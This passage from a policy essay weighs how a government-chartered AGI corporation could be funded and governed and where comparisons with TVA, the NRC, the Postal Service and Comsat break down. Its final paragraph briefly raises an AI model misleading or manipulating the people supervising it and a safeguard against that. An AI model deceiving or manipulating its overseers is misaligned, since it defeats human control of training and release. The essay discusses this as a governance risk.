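Under the wholly owned charter, the corporation could borrow at most half of this sum, and only if it had no existing debt. Congress would have to provide the rest and could first demand the test results and cost estimates, which makes its control of funding the strongest check in the charter. But a divided Congress might also refuse the money for reasons unrelated to AI, leaving data centres half-built and chips losing value every month.

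The mixed corporation could sell shares. Anthropic raised about $81 billion that way in November 2026, so $100 billion is conceivable for a company that investors believe in. If the corporation were worth $400 billion before a sale of that size, the Treasury's stake would fall from 20 to 16 percent unless it bought more shares. The Treasury would keep its four seats, because the charter fixes them.

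If the corporation sold bonds, lenders might ignore the clause denying a federal guarantee, because the government would own part of the company and its departments might depend on the company's models. Congress could require a large cushion of shareholders' money, which Fannie Mae lacked, but that would make raising $100 billion more expensive.

### Voters' control and presidential control

The objection to protected directors is that voters could not remove them. Chief Justice Roberts wrote in *Slaughter* that when officials use power badly, people know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". A board that decided how AGI entered the economy would make political choices about jobs and security, and technical expertise doesn't entitle its members to make those choices for everyone else.

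The opposing objection is that, without protection, the corporation becomes the president's instrument, perhaps a more convenient one than a department because it would have its own revenue and be exempt from some management laws. An election every four years is also a slow remedy if a president uses the system to influence the election.

Both objections are sound, but they apply to different decisions. Elected officials have a strong claim to decide whether the corporation should exist and what it is for, but a much weaker claim to decide whether a model passed a test or the accounts are accurate. A president also has an obvious interest in the results of those tests and audits. The case for independence is therefore stronger for testers and auditors than for directors who decide how the government uses AGI. After *Slaughter*, Congress can probably secure that independence only for people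 who report to Congress and have no power to act on what they find.

### Where the comparison with power, mail and satellites fails

Congress knew roughly what it was authorising when it created the TVA in 1933, because dams do much the same thing every year. An AI model can gain abilities that its developers did not expect, so a charter can't list every use in advance. A thief could also copy the model, which is not a risk with a dam.

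An AI regulator with the legal powers of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) would also know much less about the models it licensed than the NRC knows about reactors. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, the NRC requires designers to show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. Nobody can yet calculate a comparable figure for an advanced model, or make a complete safety case for one much more capable than today's.

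The Postal Service provides a familiar service at published prices, and customers notice when the mail is late, but the public might not notice if a government department misused a model in secret. Comsat needed NASA's rockets and other countries' ground stations, which gave outsiders a say in what it did. An AGI corporation would need chips and electricity, but once it had them it could run its models without anyone else's agreement.

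Older corporations could also go longer without a working board. TVA survived nine months without a quorum, but an AI developer might train and release a new model in that time. No earlier corporation had to guard against its product misleading the people supervising it. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that whoever is on duty to stop a training run should have no contact with the model, in case it has learned to manipulate people.
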